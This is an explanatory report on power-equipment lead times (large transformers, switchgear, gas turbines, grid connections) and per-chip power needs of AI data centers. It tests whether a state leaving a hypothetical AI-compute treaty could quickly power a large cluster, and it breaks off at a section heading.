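# Waits for transformers, gas turbines and grid connections, and whether a state leaving an AI treaty could avoid them

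## What a new AI cluster needs from the power system

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, which hold thousands of specialized chips called AI accelerators. A cluster is a group of accelerators networked to work on one task, and the largest clusters draw as much electricity as a city. Bringing that much power to one site requires large power transformers, which link high-voltage lines to substations and power plants. It usually also requires a grid connection, meaning the studies, agreements and construction that must be completed before a new user may draw from the grid. Some owners instead build their own power plants beside the data center, most often with gas turbines. In much of the world, transformers, grid connections and gas turbines each take years to obtain.

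Suppose that a group of states had agreed by treaty to limit AI computing, and that one of them left and its factories started making AI accelerators. The other states would have years to respond if the electricity for those accelerators took years to arrive, but very little time if it took months. The case is hypothetical, because no such treaty exists and the proposals for one differ in what they would limit. The evidence on equipment, grids and construction is real, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026. China is the obvious state to test the case on, because it makes its own accelerators and has a state-directed economy, in which the government can order firms, grids and banks to put a project first.

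### From the generator to the rack

A power plant's generator usually produces electricity at between 10 and 25 kilovolts, which is too low for sending it long distances. The power in a wire is voltage times current, while the heat lost from the wire grows with the square of the current. Raising the voltage from, say, 20 to 400 kilovolts therefore delivers the same power with a twentieth of the current and a four-hundredth of the loss. A generator step-up transformer beside the power plant raises the voltage, and a transmission line carries the power to a substation near the data center. There, one or more large power transformers lower the voltage to tens of kilovolts.

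A transformer is usually called "large" if it is rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. A site needs slightly more than one MVA of transformer capacity per megawatt of load, because voltage and current on an alternating-current grid do not peak at exactly the same moment.

Switchgear stands on both sides of the transformers. It consists of circuit breakers, which cut off a faulty section within a fraction of a second, and switches that let a crew isolate equipment before working on it. No grid company will put a substation into service without switchgear.

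After the substation, the equipment comes in smaller units. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining path as a cascade in which the voltage keeps falling and the current keeps rising. Transformers beside each building lower the voltage to a few hundred volts, and converters then turn the supply into direct current, conventionally at 48 volts, for the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A rack drawing one megawatt would need about 20,000 amps at that voltage, more than a practical conductor inside a rack can easily carry, so Nvidia and others are moving to 800 volts. This makes little difference to the waits for equipment, because it changes only the last few meters of the path and the site still needs a high-voltage transformer at its edge.

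Two kinds of backup supply protect the load. When the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply, essentially a bank of batteries with a converter, takes over at once and holds the load until a slower source can start, usually a row of diesel generators. Owners often size the generators to carry the whole site, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have far less, according to *Methodology* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company filings. Training runs save their progress at intervals, and Song and colleagues report that the computing value of such interruptible work, per unit of electricity, is less than a tenth that of on-demand services with guaranteed performance. A state in a hurry could therefore open a cluster meant only for training without diesel generators and accept losing some hours of work in a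 blackout, but the cluster would still need a transformer and breakers.

The owner can also avoid the long transmission line by building a power plant next to the site, which is called on-site or behind-the-meter generation. The plant still needs switchgear and, in most designs, transformers. Epoch AI observes that a site that starts on its own power almost always connects to the grid eventually.

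A cluster also needs a way to keep its demand steady. During training, thousands of accelerators perform the same computation in lockstep, so their power consumption jumps and drops together. Song and colleagues report that Alberta's grid operator lets a large load change by no more than 10 megawatts a minute, and Denmark's by no more than 60. Under Alberta's rule, a 200-megawatt swing would have to take at least twenty minutes, but the chips can cause one almost instantly. On-site batteries can absorb the difference. A government could waive the rule for a favored project, but it would then have to tolerate the oscillations, which in reported cases have spread from a facility to the grid.

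### How much power a cluster draws

Published figures for power per accelerator disagree by a factor of two or more, mostly because they count different things. Some count the chip alone. A server adds ordinary processors, memory and networking to it, and the data hall adds shared switches and management machines; the total up to this point is IT power. Cooling, lighting and conversion losses bring it up to total facility power. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates a factor of 1.53 from chip to server, 1.14 from server to IT power and 1.4 from IT power to the whole facility:

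1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44

A chip with a nominal draw of one kilowatt therefore needs 2.44 kilowatts from the power system at peak. Epoch AI sets the last factor at 1.2 for Google, Amazon and similar firms, because their cooling wastes less power.

An AI cluster needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, everything included. This estimate matches the first Colossus data center in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the US electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, puts the peak capacity there at about 150 megawatts for 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, a million chips would need 1.5 gigawatts, but the H100 came out in 2022 and its successors draw more power.

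The best figure for a current Nvidia system comes from a stock-market filing by SpaceX, whose AI arm now owns the Colossus sites. The filing reports a cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 megawatts of "compute power" at the newer site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets this as server power, which is consistent with the site's cooling equipment. Server power is then 2.0 kilowatts per chip. Including shared network equipment raises IT power to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, and including cooling and losses raises the total to 3.2 kilowatts. The filing's numbers for the slightly older GB200 are about 5% lower.

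*Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications*, from the Chinese electronics company Huawei, lists a cabinet with 64 Ascend 950DT chips and a 100-kilowatt power supply, which is 1.6 kilowatts per chip. If Epoch AI's ratios hold for Chinese sites, the figure is 1.8 kilowatts with shared network equipment and 2.5 with cooling and losses as well. The true draw may be lower, because a power supply's rating is its maximum. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects another 135 megawatts of IT power for a building under construction at Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) expects 75,600 of the 950DT chips at the site. That also works out to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, although Epoch AI may well have started from the same cabinet specifications.

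Horinger today has an estimated 112,000 accelerators, nearly all of them Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C. Together they have 170 megawatts of IT power, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Epoch AI usually infers the number of chips from the power, so the per-chip figure needs an outside check. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that a Huawei system of 384 such chips uses 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. Per chip, that is 77% of the Nvidia figure, or about 1.5 kilowatts.

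| System | IT power per chip | Whole site, per chip | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | – | 1.5 kW | 150 MW | 1.5 GW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 kW | 2.1 kW | 210 MW | 2.1 GW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1.8 kW | 2.5 kW | 250 MW | 2.5 GW |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 kW | 3.2 kW | 320 MW | 3.2 GW |

The last three rows use a factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses, and a factor of 1.2 would make them about a seventh lower. The round figure of 1.5 kilowatts is too low for anything a state would install now, because the GB300 needs more than double that figure and even the older Huawei chip needs 40% more than it.

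The largest operating site in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its IT power at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. With Amazon's lower overhead, New Carlisle would draw roughly 1.24 gigawatts from the power system at full load. A cluster of 100,000 current chips would need a fifth to a quarter as much power, and a cluster of a million would need two to two and a half times as much. Nobody has yet built a site large enough for a million chips, but Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would have room for about a million GB300s at the 2,263 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI projects for 2028.

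What counts as a large cluster is changing quickly. The first Colossus, at 150 megawatts, hosted the most power-intensive training runs known when EPRI published in August 2025. The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026).

Chinese sites are smaller so far. Horinger has 170 megawatts, and a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has 221. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects 700 megawatts for that campus in the third quarter of 2027. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in the same region, which may become larger still. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the chips would need 400 megawatts, and the whole project is planned to reach about a gigawatt. DeepSeek intends to use these chips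 to answer users rather than to train models, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make.

Counting chips understates how much power a state with weaker chips would need. Epoch AI expresses each site's computing capacity as the number of H100 chips with the same peak performance. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 480 per megawatt of IT power, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1,112,000, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Huawei's older chip, the 910C, therefore uses about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing, which is also the ratio Patel and colleagues found. To match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, a state would need 2.3 gigawatts of IT power and perhaps 3.3 gigawatts in total.

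A data center rarely draws its maximum power, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, but the owner has to order transformers and lines that can carry the peak. A 320-megawatt site needs about 340 MVA of transformer capacity. That takes four 100 MVA units or two larger ones, plus another if the owner wants a spare. If the power comes from a new plant, the step-up transformers there add about the same capacity again.

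The owner does not need all of this on the first day, because data centers open in stages. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. By October the first 110,000 chips were running on power from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and by June 2026 the site had reached 946 megawatts. How soon a site can run its first 100,000 chips therefore depends on when it gets its first few hundred megawatts, however large it will eventually be.

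### Lead time, queue time, work time and the critical path

The eight months at Colossus 2 were unusually short. Song and colleagues give 18 to 36 months as the typical time to build a data center and 5 to 10 years for the grid work. Only part of a figure such as "five years" is time spent waiting behind other customers, and that is the only part a government can remove by moving a customer up the list.

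Lead time is the time from placing an order to delivery. It consists of queue time, when the maker is serving other customers, and work time, which is spent designing, making, testing, shipping and installing. Priority alone can remove only the queue time.

Suppose a customer orders a custom dining table and a set of chairs on the same day and wants to host a dinner as soon as both arrive. The carpenter has six weeks of other orders to finish and then needs two weeks to make the table, so the table's lead time is eight weeks. The chairs take three weeks. The dinner has to wait eight weeks because the table is on the critical path. When several chains of tasks run at the same time, the critical path is the longest one, which sets the finishing date. If the carpenter agrees to make the table first, its lead time drops to two weeks, but the dinner can only move up to week three because the chairs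 are now on the critical path.

If a project's tasks all start together and task *i* has queue time *q*ᵢ and work time *w*ᵢ, the project takes as long as the largest sum *q*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ. A government that could put its project first in every queue would cut this to the largest *w*ᵢ. Other customers would wait longer, which would harm the country but not delay the cluster. Reducing the work time takes measures other than priority, such as adding a second shift at the factory, using a transformer from a warehouse or simplifying the design.

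Some tasks in a project must follow one another, so their times add up. Crews cannot install servers until the building is ready, and Epoch AI allows about three months for installation at Chinese sites. Chip production, transformer delivery and grid work proceed while the building is constructed and fitted out, so power determines the completion date only if the power work takes the longest.

### The argument in four premises

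The best-known claim that power would not hold China back comes from Patel and colleagues, under the heading "China has No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Their evidence is that China has added as much power capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. They were explaining why Huawei can sell a system that wastes electricity, and were not writing about a treaty. In 2026 Tom's Hardware similarly concluded that China can build a one-gigawatt data center much faster than it can produce the accelerators to fill it. According to the article, Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in the previous year, which would need about 1.7 gigawatts if all of them were 910Cs.

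Applied to a state that has just left a treaty, the argument has four premises:

1. The state has idle generating capacity.
2. The power from that capacity can reach the site.
3. The state can get transformers and switchgear without a long wait.
4. The government can order permission and construction.

The conclusion is that power would not set the date of the first large cluster.

This conclusion requires only that power arrive no later than the chips and the building, so a wait for transformers matters only if it is longer than the waits for both. Suppose the transformers take fifteen months. If the factories need two years to make 100,000 accelerators, the transformers don't affect the conclusion. But if the state already had the accelerators when it left the treaty, the fifteen-month wait could delay the cluster and make the conclusion wrong.

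All four premises must hold for a cluster that runs on the grid, because each covers a different link between generator and rack. Idle power stations don't help, for example, if the lines between them and the site are full. With on-site generation, the premises about idle capacity and transmission no longer need to hold, but the state must then obtain turbines or some other new plant, which may have its own lead time.

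A cluster of 100,000 current accelerators needs 250 to 320 megawatts, about what one generating unit of a modest power station can supply. A large country could probably find that much even in a year when supply is tight. A cluster of a million accelerators needs ten times as much power at one site, and any of the premises could fail at that scale. The "first large cluster" in the conclusion is therefore best read as the one with 100,000 accelerators.

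The growth that Patel and colleagues cite only partly supports the premise about idle capacity, because a cluster that runs around the clock also needs power during the evening peak, and a power station that the country already needs then is not idle. The growth also doesn't show whether or when a particular site in Inner Mongolia could get a 200 MVA transformer.

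## Large power transformers: how long they take and why

Factories build large power transformers to order. *Innovation for the transformer supply chain* (Pereira, 2026), a presentation published by the US grid operator PJM, puts average production at about 1.3 units per design. A buyer can therefore rarely use a unit made for somebody else, and most orders start with months of engineering.

### How a factory makes one

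A transformer has two or more coils of wire, called windings, around a shared iron core. Alternating current in one winding magnetizes the core first one way and then the other, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the other winding. The voltages have the same ratio as the numbers of turns, so if the first winding has eleven times as many turns as the second, the transformer reduces 220 kilovolts to 20.

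Engineers first work out the energy losses, the cooling and the forces that a short circuit would put on the windings. They also check that the finished unit will fit under the bridges on its route. While the buyer reviews the drawings, the factory orders steel, copper wire and specialist parts such as bushings, the insulators that carry the high-voltage conductors through the tank wall.

The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which is iron with about 3% silicon. The mill rolls and heats it so that its crystals line up and the sheet magnetizes easily in one direction. On a 50-hertz grid the magnetism reverses a hundred times a second, and ordinary steel would waste far more energy as heat. Workers stack thousands of these sheets, each a fraction of a millimeter thick. Meanwhile, others guide paper-covered copper conductor onto a slowly turning cylinder to form the windings. This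 takes a lot of skill, because a small flaw in the paper can destroy the transformer years later.

After assembly, workers dry the core and windings in a vacuum oven for days, because the paper insulation absorbs water from the air and insulates badly when damp. The factory then seals them in a steel tank, fills it with oil and tests the unit with voltage surges that imitate lightning. If a unit fails, workers have to take it apart, which can add months.

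The largest units weigh about 400 tons, according to Pereira. Crews usually drain the oil before the journey, and the heaviest loads need special rail cars or road trailers. At the site, another crew mounts the bushings and radiators, refills the tank with oil and repeats some of the tests.

Lead-time surveys measure whole orders, not the separate steps. The durations below are rough estimates for a 200 to 300 MVA unit, assuming the factory already has its materials.

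| Step | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| Design and the buyer's approval | 4–12 weeks |
| Core and windings, at the same time | 4–8 weeks |
| Assembly and drying | 2–4 weeks |
| Oil filling and factory tests | 2–4 weeks |
| Transport within one country | 1–4 weeks |
| Installation and site tests | 4–8 weeks |
| Total | 17–40 weeks |

On these estimates, a transformer leaves the factory 12 to 28 weeks after the order and can carry power after four to nine months. Repeating an existing design avoids most of the time in the first row.

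Two reported figures suggest that the estimates are about right. TBEA, one of China's largest makers, says it usually takes three to six months to produce a transformer, with longer delivery for some large projects, according to *陸傳統變壓器出口大爆發 至少還會旺三年*, a June 2026 article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. TBEA also makes smaller transformers, so a 240 MVA unit may well be near the upper end of that range. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives an average lead time of around 50 weeks in 2021, before the current shortage. Customers waited in line then too, so the factory work must on average have taken less than 50 weeks.

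### How long buyers wait

The most widely quoted lead times come from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), written with the trade group American Clean Power. In the second quarter of 2025, US buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 143 weeks for a generator step-up transformer, down from 138 and 148 weeks in the first quarter. Wood Mackenzie sorts units by type, not by voltage or size, so the averages mix smaller units with very large ones.

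Publications in 2026 still present these figures as current. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives an average wait of 128 weeks, but says the biggest units now take three to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the boom. Analysts at the consultancy PwC, cited in pv magazine (2026), put the maximum at four years, as does *Solving the Gridlock* from RMI, a US energy research institute. The summary of Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (November 2026) says the wait may exceed three years.

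Simple Thread's *The Equipment Doesn’t Wait for the Approval* gives a wait of more than 160 weeks in 2026 for substation transformers, not step-up units. It names no survey for this figure, so it is weak evidence that the average has risen since mid-2025. Waits for the very largest units do seem to have become longer.

Most of the 128 weeks is queue time. If a unit needs 12 to 28 weeks of work before it leaves the factory, the other 100 to 116 weeks are waiting. Even if all 50 weeks of the 2021 average were work, 78 weeks, or three fifths of the total, would still be waiting. Part of that time may be the factory's own wait for steel or copper wire. A government that wanted to remove the whole queue would therefore need priority with the suppliers of those materials as well as at the factory.

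Other equipment arrives sooner. Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for switchgear at 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, although The Next Web reports that some suppliers have sold nearly all their output through 2028. Lead times for the small distribution transformers that serve local networks peaked at over 100 weeks in 2023 and have since eased, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for makers of electrical equipment.

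### Why supply grows slowly

US demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, mainly because every new wind or solar farm needs at least one. Demand for substation transformers rose by 116%. Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* estimated that the US would be 30% short of power transformers in 2025, even with imports making up 80% of the supply.

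Prices have given makers a strong reason to expand. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that margins on power transformers have quadrupled. But factories take years to build and to reach full output. *Transformers in 2026*, in the trade magazine POWER, lists the main projects. Siemens Energy expects its first US plant for large units, in Charlotte, to start production in early 2027. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a plant in Virginia that should become the country's largest by 2028.

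Makers also remember earlier booms that left them with too much capacity. According to RMI, this history has led executives to doubt that demand will last. Their caution looks reasonable given Wood Mackenzie's forecast that the US shortage of step-up transformers will shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030. The forecast reflects both new factories and cuts in government support for wind and solar power. A company that decided on a new plant today might open it just as the shortage ended. But Wood Mackenzie's analyst Ben Boucher expects supply problems to last well into the 2030s, since other kinds of demand keep growing.

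Materials also limit production. RMI reports that the US has only two commercial suppliers of electrical steel. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion article by a company president, says the mills that make core steel are running at capacity. Wood Mackenzie found that copper wire for windings was also a bottleneck, because few suppliers make it to the required specifications. New assembly plants do little to ease either constraint.

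Makers also tell RMI that a shortage of skilled technicians is one of the largest obstacles to expansion. Custom design makes this worse, since workers who build an average of 1.3 units per design gain little from repetition. RMI expects extra shifts and production lines at existing factories to help sooner than new plants would. A government that wanted transformers sooner could order the same measures if it could find enough workers.

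### The Johns Hopkins estimate of the shortage

In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) of Johns Hopkins tried to calculate how much equipment the US could be short of by 2030. Manufacturers seldom publish their production capacity, so the researchers used the supply of metals as a proxy.

They began with demand, including the replacement of old equipment. The chance that a unit has failed by age *t* is

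F(*t*) = 1 − exp[−(*t*/α)^β]

For transformers they set α at 49.6 years and β at 4.6, which gives a median life of about 46 years. A pessimistic version gives 39. If C(*y*) is the capacity needed for growth in year *y*, the total to install is

T(*y*) = C(*y*) + Σₖ T(*k*) · [F(*y* − *k*) − F(*y* − *k* − 1)]

where the sum runs over all earlier years *k* and counts the units from each that fail in year *y*. To find C(*y*), Yao and Dvorkin multiplied each new gigawatt of generation by 5.67 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, thousands of MVA) of transformers. Of this, 1.1 GVA is for stepping up at the power plant, 2.25 for transmission and 2.32 for local distribution. They added 1.25 GVA per gigawatt of data-center demand for the data centers' own transformers.

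They then estimated how much metal each kind of equipment contains. Grid transformers take an average of 1,030 tonnes of steel and 66 tonnes of copper per GVA. To estimate the metal supply, they used international production and trade tables. These cover only electrical machinery as a whole, so they used US manufacturing statistics to assign 4.6% of that industry's metal to grid equipment. In the model, manufacturers build as much equipment each year as the metal allows. When metal runs short, it goes first to grid transformers, then to equipment for power plants, and last to equipment for data centers and car chargers.

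In the high-growth scenario, the US needs 947 GVA of equipment in 2030 and falls short by 270 GVA, or 28.5%. The shortage rises to 274 GVA if equipment wears out sooner. These totals include the electronics that connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, as well as backup supplies for data centers. Grid transformers alone are 107 GVA short, or 14.5%.

With moderate growth, the total shortage in 2030 is 120 GVA, all of it in equipment other than grid transformers, which are fully supplied. Dvorkin nevertheless told Newsweek that transformer shortages were likely by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). In the moderate scenario, only the data centers' own transformers are short, by 40%, largely because the model allocates supply to them last. A government that gave a cluster priority would reverse that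 order.

Copper runs out first, in 2027. With 6.75% more copper available, the high-growth shortage falls only to 247 GVA, because steel then becomes the limit. The shortage is more sensitive to the 4.6% share, which ranged from 4.15% to 4.99% between 2012 and 2021. Across that range, the shortage falls from 347 GVA to 202 GVA.

Metal supply can indicate which materials are likely to become scarce and which industries will compete for them, but not how many transformers a factory can wind, dry and test in a year. Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge that the true shortage could therefore be worse than their model suggests. It could also be milder, because the model has no prices. A transformer maker whose margins have quadrupled can outbid many other users of copper, but the model keeps its industry's share of the metal fixed.

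The published copper figures are also hard to reconcile. In the model, 631 GVA of grid transformers are built in 2030, which at 66 tonnes per GVA would take about 42,000 tonnes of copper. Yet the study reports a copper flow of 9,200 tonnes for all grid equipment that year. The two figures may have been calculated differently, but the study's date for copper running out should be treated with caution.

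A state in a hurry could reduce its need for new transformers by running them above their usual limits in cold weather. Grid companies normally limit a transformer to a fixed rating, but it can safely carry more on a cold day. In one of the study's tests, using this margin to cut the need for new transformers by 10% reduces the 2030 shortage of grid transformers from 107 to 33 GVA, with no new factories.

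### Whether buyers cause the wait

POWER reports that some brokers who sell transformers deny there is a real shortage. They say manufacturers have enough capacity, but buyers look for it in too few places. Dunlop also attributes the delays partly to procurement, though he accepts that equipment makers can't keep up.

The brokers' claims have some merit. Utilities buy from lists of preferred suppliers, and RMI reports that new makers struggle to get onto these lists, while some countries have spare production capacity. Utilities also insist on their own designs, which prevents them from sharing units or ordering identical ones in batches. A buyer willing to take a standard design from an unfamiliar maker could probably get a transformer much sooner than the average US wait suggests.

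Purchasing habits can't fully explain the waits, though. The steel mills Dunlop describes would be just as busy if utilities bought from other factories that used the same steel. The US deficit Wood Mackenzie reports remains even after heavy imports. Many of the makers outside the usual lists are Chinese, and their order books are now filling up too.

The disagreement matters less for a state with its own transformer industry. Such a state could accept domestic makers and standard designs without persuading dozens of utilities, which would remove most of whatever part of the wait comes from purchasing habits.

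### Chinese factories and their order books

China made more than half of the world's transformers in 2025, with output worth more than 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion), according to Luo Junjie of the China Machinery Industry Federation in *中国变压器走俏全球*, from the Chinese news outlet Huanqiu. Cai Yiqing of the China Electricity Council puts the country's share of world capacity at about 60%, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球AI算力建設爆發 陸變壓器訂單排到2027年底*. Both speak for Chinese industry and have reason to choose flattering figures. A UBS analyst quoted in SunSirs' *Global Transformer Shortage Widens as China Firms Ramp Up Production* called China's share of the world market "not very large".

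These claims may be compatible if the analyst meant sales abroad. China exported transformers worth 64.6 billion yuan in 2025, about a fifth of its output by value. The rest stayed in China. Those transformers add little to the country's share of foreign markets, but they would be available to its government if it wanted them.

Chinese makers also depend less on foreign suppliers than American ones do. Huanqiu describes China as self-sufficient in key components, and Cai says the country controls the entire supply chain, which presumably includes electrical steel. If so, a trade embargo imposed after China left a treaty would not stop its transformer factories, and might free capacity now used for exports to fill domestic orders.

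Delivery times are harder to establish, especially for domestic buyers. A company in Foshan claims to deliver in less than a fifth of the time Western makers take, which would be about 25 weeks against a US wait of 127. But its main product is the dry-type transformer, a smaller unit without oil that stands inside or beside a data-center building. The export boom also consists largely of small units. The average exported transformer cost 205,000 yuan, about $29,000, while a large power transformer costs millions of dollars. TBEA's figure of three to six months is better evidence for large units, although it comes from a statement about foreign orders.

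Chinese factories have queues too. In February 2026 one in Jiangsu had orders until the end of 2027, so a new customer could expect to wait almost two years. In March, Huanqiu's *全球争购中国变压器!工厂订单已排到2027年……* described factories across the country running at full load, including one in Henan with orders only until June. *2026 年电气设备行业展望*, an outlook by 程 connected with the rating agency Dagong, finds that the industry has ample capacity overall but is short of high-end equipment. Large power transformers are closer to the high end, so a domestic buyer without priority might wait from a few months to two years.

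Some customers in the queue are foreign, and they pay better. One Chinese maker reports gross margins of 50–70% abroad and 10–15% at home. In a free market, domestic buyers would wait longer as a result, but a government able to redirect orders could make room by displacing foreign customers, without delaying any Chinese power project.

### How many transformers a gigawatt needs

Suppose that a state builds an AI data center that draws one gigawatt in total. That is enough for about 310,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At 0.95 megawatts per MVA, the site needs

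1,000 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1,050 MVA

A common size for transformers in substations on China's 220-kilovolt network is 240 MVA. Four of them can carry 960 MVA, which is too little for the site, so it needs five, with a capacity of 1,200 MVA. If one of the five failed, the site would have to reduce its load, so the owner would want a sixth as a spare, bringing the total to 1,440 MVA.

In addition to these large units, the site needs up to 1,250 MVA of small transformers beside its buildings, based on Yao and Dvorkin's ratio. If a new power plant supplies the electricity, it needs about 1,100 MVA of step-up transformers as well, so on-site generation doesn't avoid the wait for transformers. 曾, 阮 and 司 (2026) argue in *美国电力投资三重驱动，中国电力设备乘风而起*, an analysis for investors in Chinese equipment makers, that on-site generation multiplies the number needed, because gas turbines, solar panels and batteries each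 require a change in voltage. A state with idle power plants has an advantage because their step-up transformers are already in place.

Six large transformers would be a tiny order for Chinese manufacturers. Even at 50 million yuan each, probably more than they would cost, the total would be 300 million yuan, a thousandth of the industry's annual output. The order is also tiny by capacity. China's generating capacity grew by roughly 300 gigawatts a year, from about 2,380 gigawatts at the end of 2021 to more than 3,300 at the end of 2024. If each gigawatt needed 5.67 GVA of transformers, as in the US, Chinese factories would have supplied about 1,700 GVA a year for growth alone. The six units' combined capacity is less than 0.1% of that.

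The true share is somewhat larger, because only some factories can build and test units of this size. But even if those factories made only a tenth of the industry's output, the order would take only about 1% of their annual production. Orders for ten such sites would take about 10%, which other customers would probably notice. The six units for one site would also need modest amounts of material, about 1,500 tonnes of steel and 95 tonnes of copper at Yao and Dvorkin's averages.

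All six transformers can share one design, so engineers only have to design it once. Two or three factories could then build them in parallel and avoid a line at the test bay. The site could also open before all six arrive, because a first cluster of 100,000 GB300 chips needs 340 MVA, which two transformers can carry.

If those two units had priority and the materials were in hand, they could be running four to nine months after the order. The state could shorten this by taking over 240 MVA units already under construction for Chinese substations. If its voltages suited the site, a nearly finished unit would need only transport and installation, which take 5 to 12 weeks.

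## Gas turbines and other power plants built beside the data center

A data center can have its transformers installed and still wait years for a grid connection. Many US developers avoid that wait by building gas-fired power plants on site, but they must then obtain the machines that drive the generators. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, found that twelve suppliers had each won more than 400 megawatts of orders for such plants at US data centers. Heavy-duty gas turbines are the most efficient of these machines and typically produce hundreds of megawatts each, but they have the longest lead time.

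### Why heavy-duty turbines are slow to make

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through rows of blades that turn a shaft. The shaft drives the compressor and a generator. Hotter gas yields more electricity from the same fuel, so the newest heavy-duty turbines run at around 1,500 °C or more. The alloy in the blades would melt at that temperature, so air flowing through narrow channels inside each blade cools the metal, and a ceramic coating shields the outside.

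To make a blade, a foundry forms a ceramic core in the shape of the blade's cooling channels and molds wax around it. Workers build a ceramic shell over the wax, melt the wax out and pour in nickel alloy under vacuum. For the most heavily stressed blades, the furnace cools the metal slowly from one end so that it solidifies as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals. Chemicals then dissolve the core, and other workshops machine and coat the blade. A flaw at any stage can ruin the blade, and each turbine needs hundreds of blades and fixed vanes, which steer the gas between the blades.

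Four Western firms do most of the casting that turbine makers don't do in their own plants: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They also supply jet engine makers, so turbine makers compete with them for the same foundries. According to Pandey and colleagues, the four casting firms are much smaller than their customers and would lose the most if they expanded for an AI boom that then ended. The blades also need yttrium, a metal that China restricts for export.

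The disks that hold the blades are another constraint. They start as very large forgings that only a few presses in the world can make. Inspectors have to find any hidden flaws before the disks spin at 3,000 or 3,600 revolutions a minute. The finished core of a large turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and travels by special barge, rail car or trailer.

Turbine makers are as wary of expanding as transformer makers, and for the same reason. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2001, just before orders collapsed. In the worst years between 2017 and 2022, GE and Siemens each made less than 10 gigawatts. GE's successor in this business, GE Vernova, is now expanding mainly inside its existing factories, where it had installed about 325 new machines by mid-2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). GE's 2001 output shows that one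 company can make three times as much as GE Vernova does today, although those turbines ran cooler and had blades that were easier to make.

### Slot reservations and the three big order books

A buyer who isn't ready to order can pay for a slot reservation, which holds a place in the maker's production schedule. The fee is usually nonrefundable. The buyer later signs a firm order for a particular machine. Siemens Energy aims to turn reservations into orders within 6 to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026), and the company benefits if prices rise in the meantime.

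Reservations are weaker evidence of demand than orders, because a buyer can cancel a reservation and lose only the fee. They still lengthen the queue, since a new customer can only take an unclaimed slot.

Three companies dominate the market for heavy-duty turbines. GE Vernova, the largest, had 116 gigawatts under contract at the end of June 2026, more than double the 55 gigawatts it reported for mid-2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it signed orders and reservations for 20 gigawatts and shipped 3 gigawatts, according to Jaffe's (2026) *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*.

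Siemens Energy had 69 gigawatts of orders at the same date. It expected 90 to 100 gigawatts by the end of September, including reservations. Its chief executive puts the wait at about three years. That assumes faster production, because the orders alone would take almost four and a half years at the 15 to 16 gigawatts it planned to deliver in 2026. The company plans to exceed 30 gigawatts a year by 2028–30. In its annual results in November, it gave the backlog only in euros, at 164 billion for all its businesses, according to dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy*.

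Mitsubishi's backlog is smaller, at 32 or 35 gigawatts (Jaffe gives both figures), but its customers wait longer. Its regional head, Javier Cavada, said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that lead times had grown from two years just after the pandemic to five years or more. Mitsubishi was already signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. It intends to double its 2024 capacity, but its finance chief has warned it will not immediately try to book twice as many orders.

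### How much of the wait is queue time

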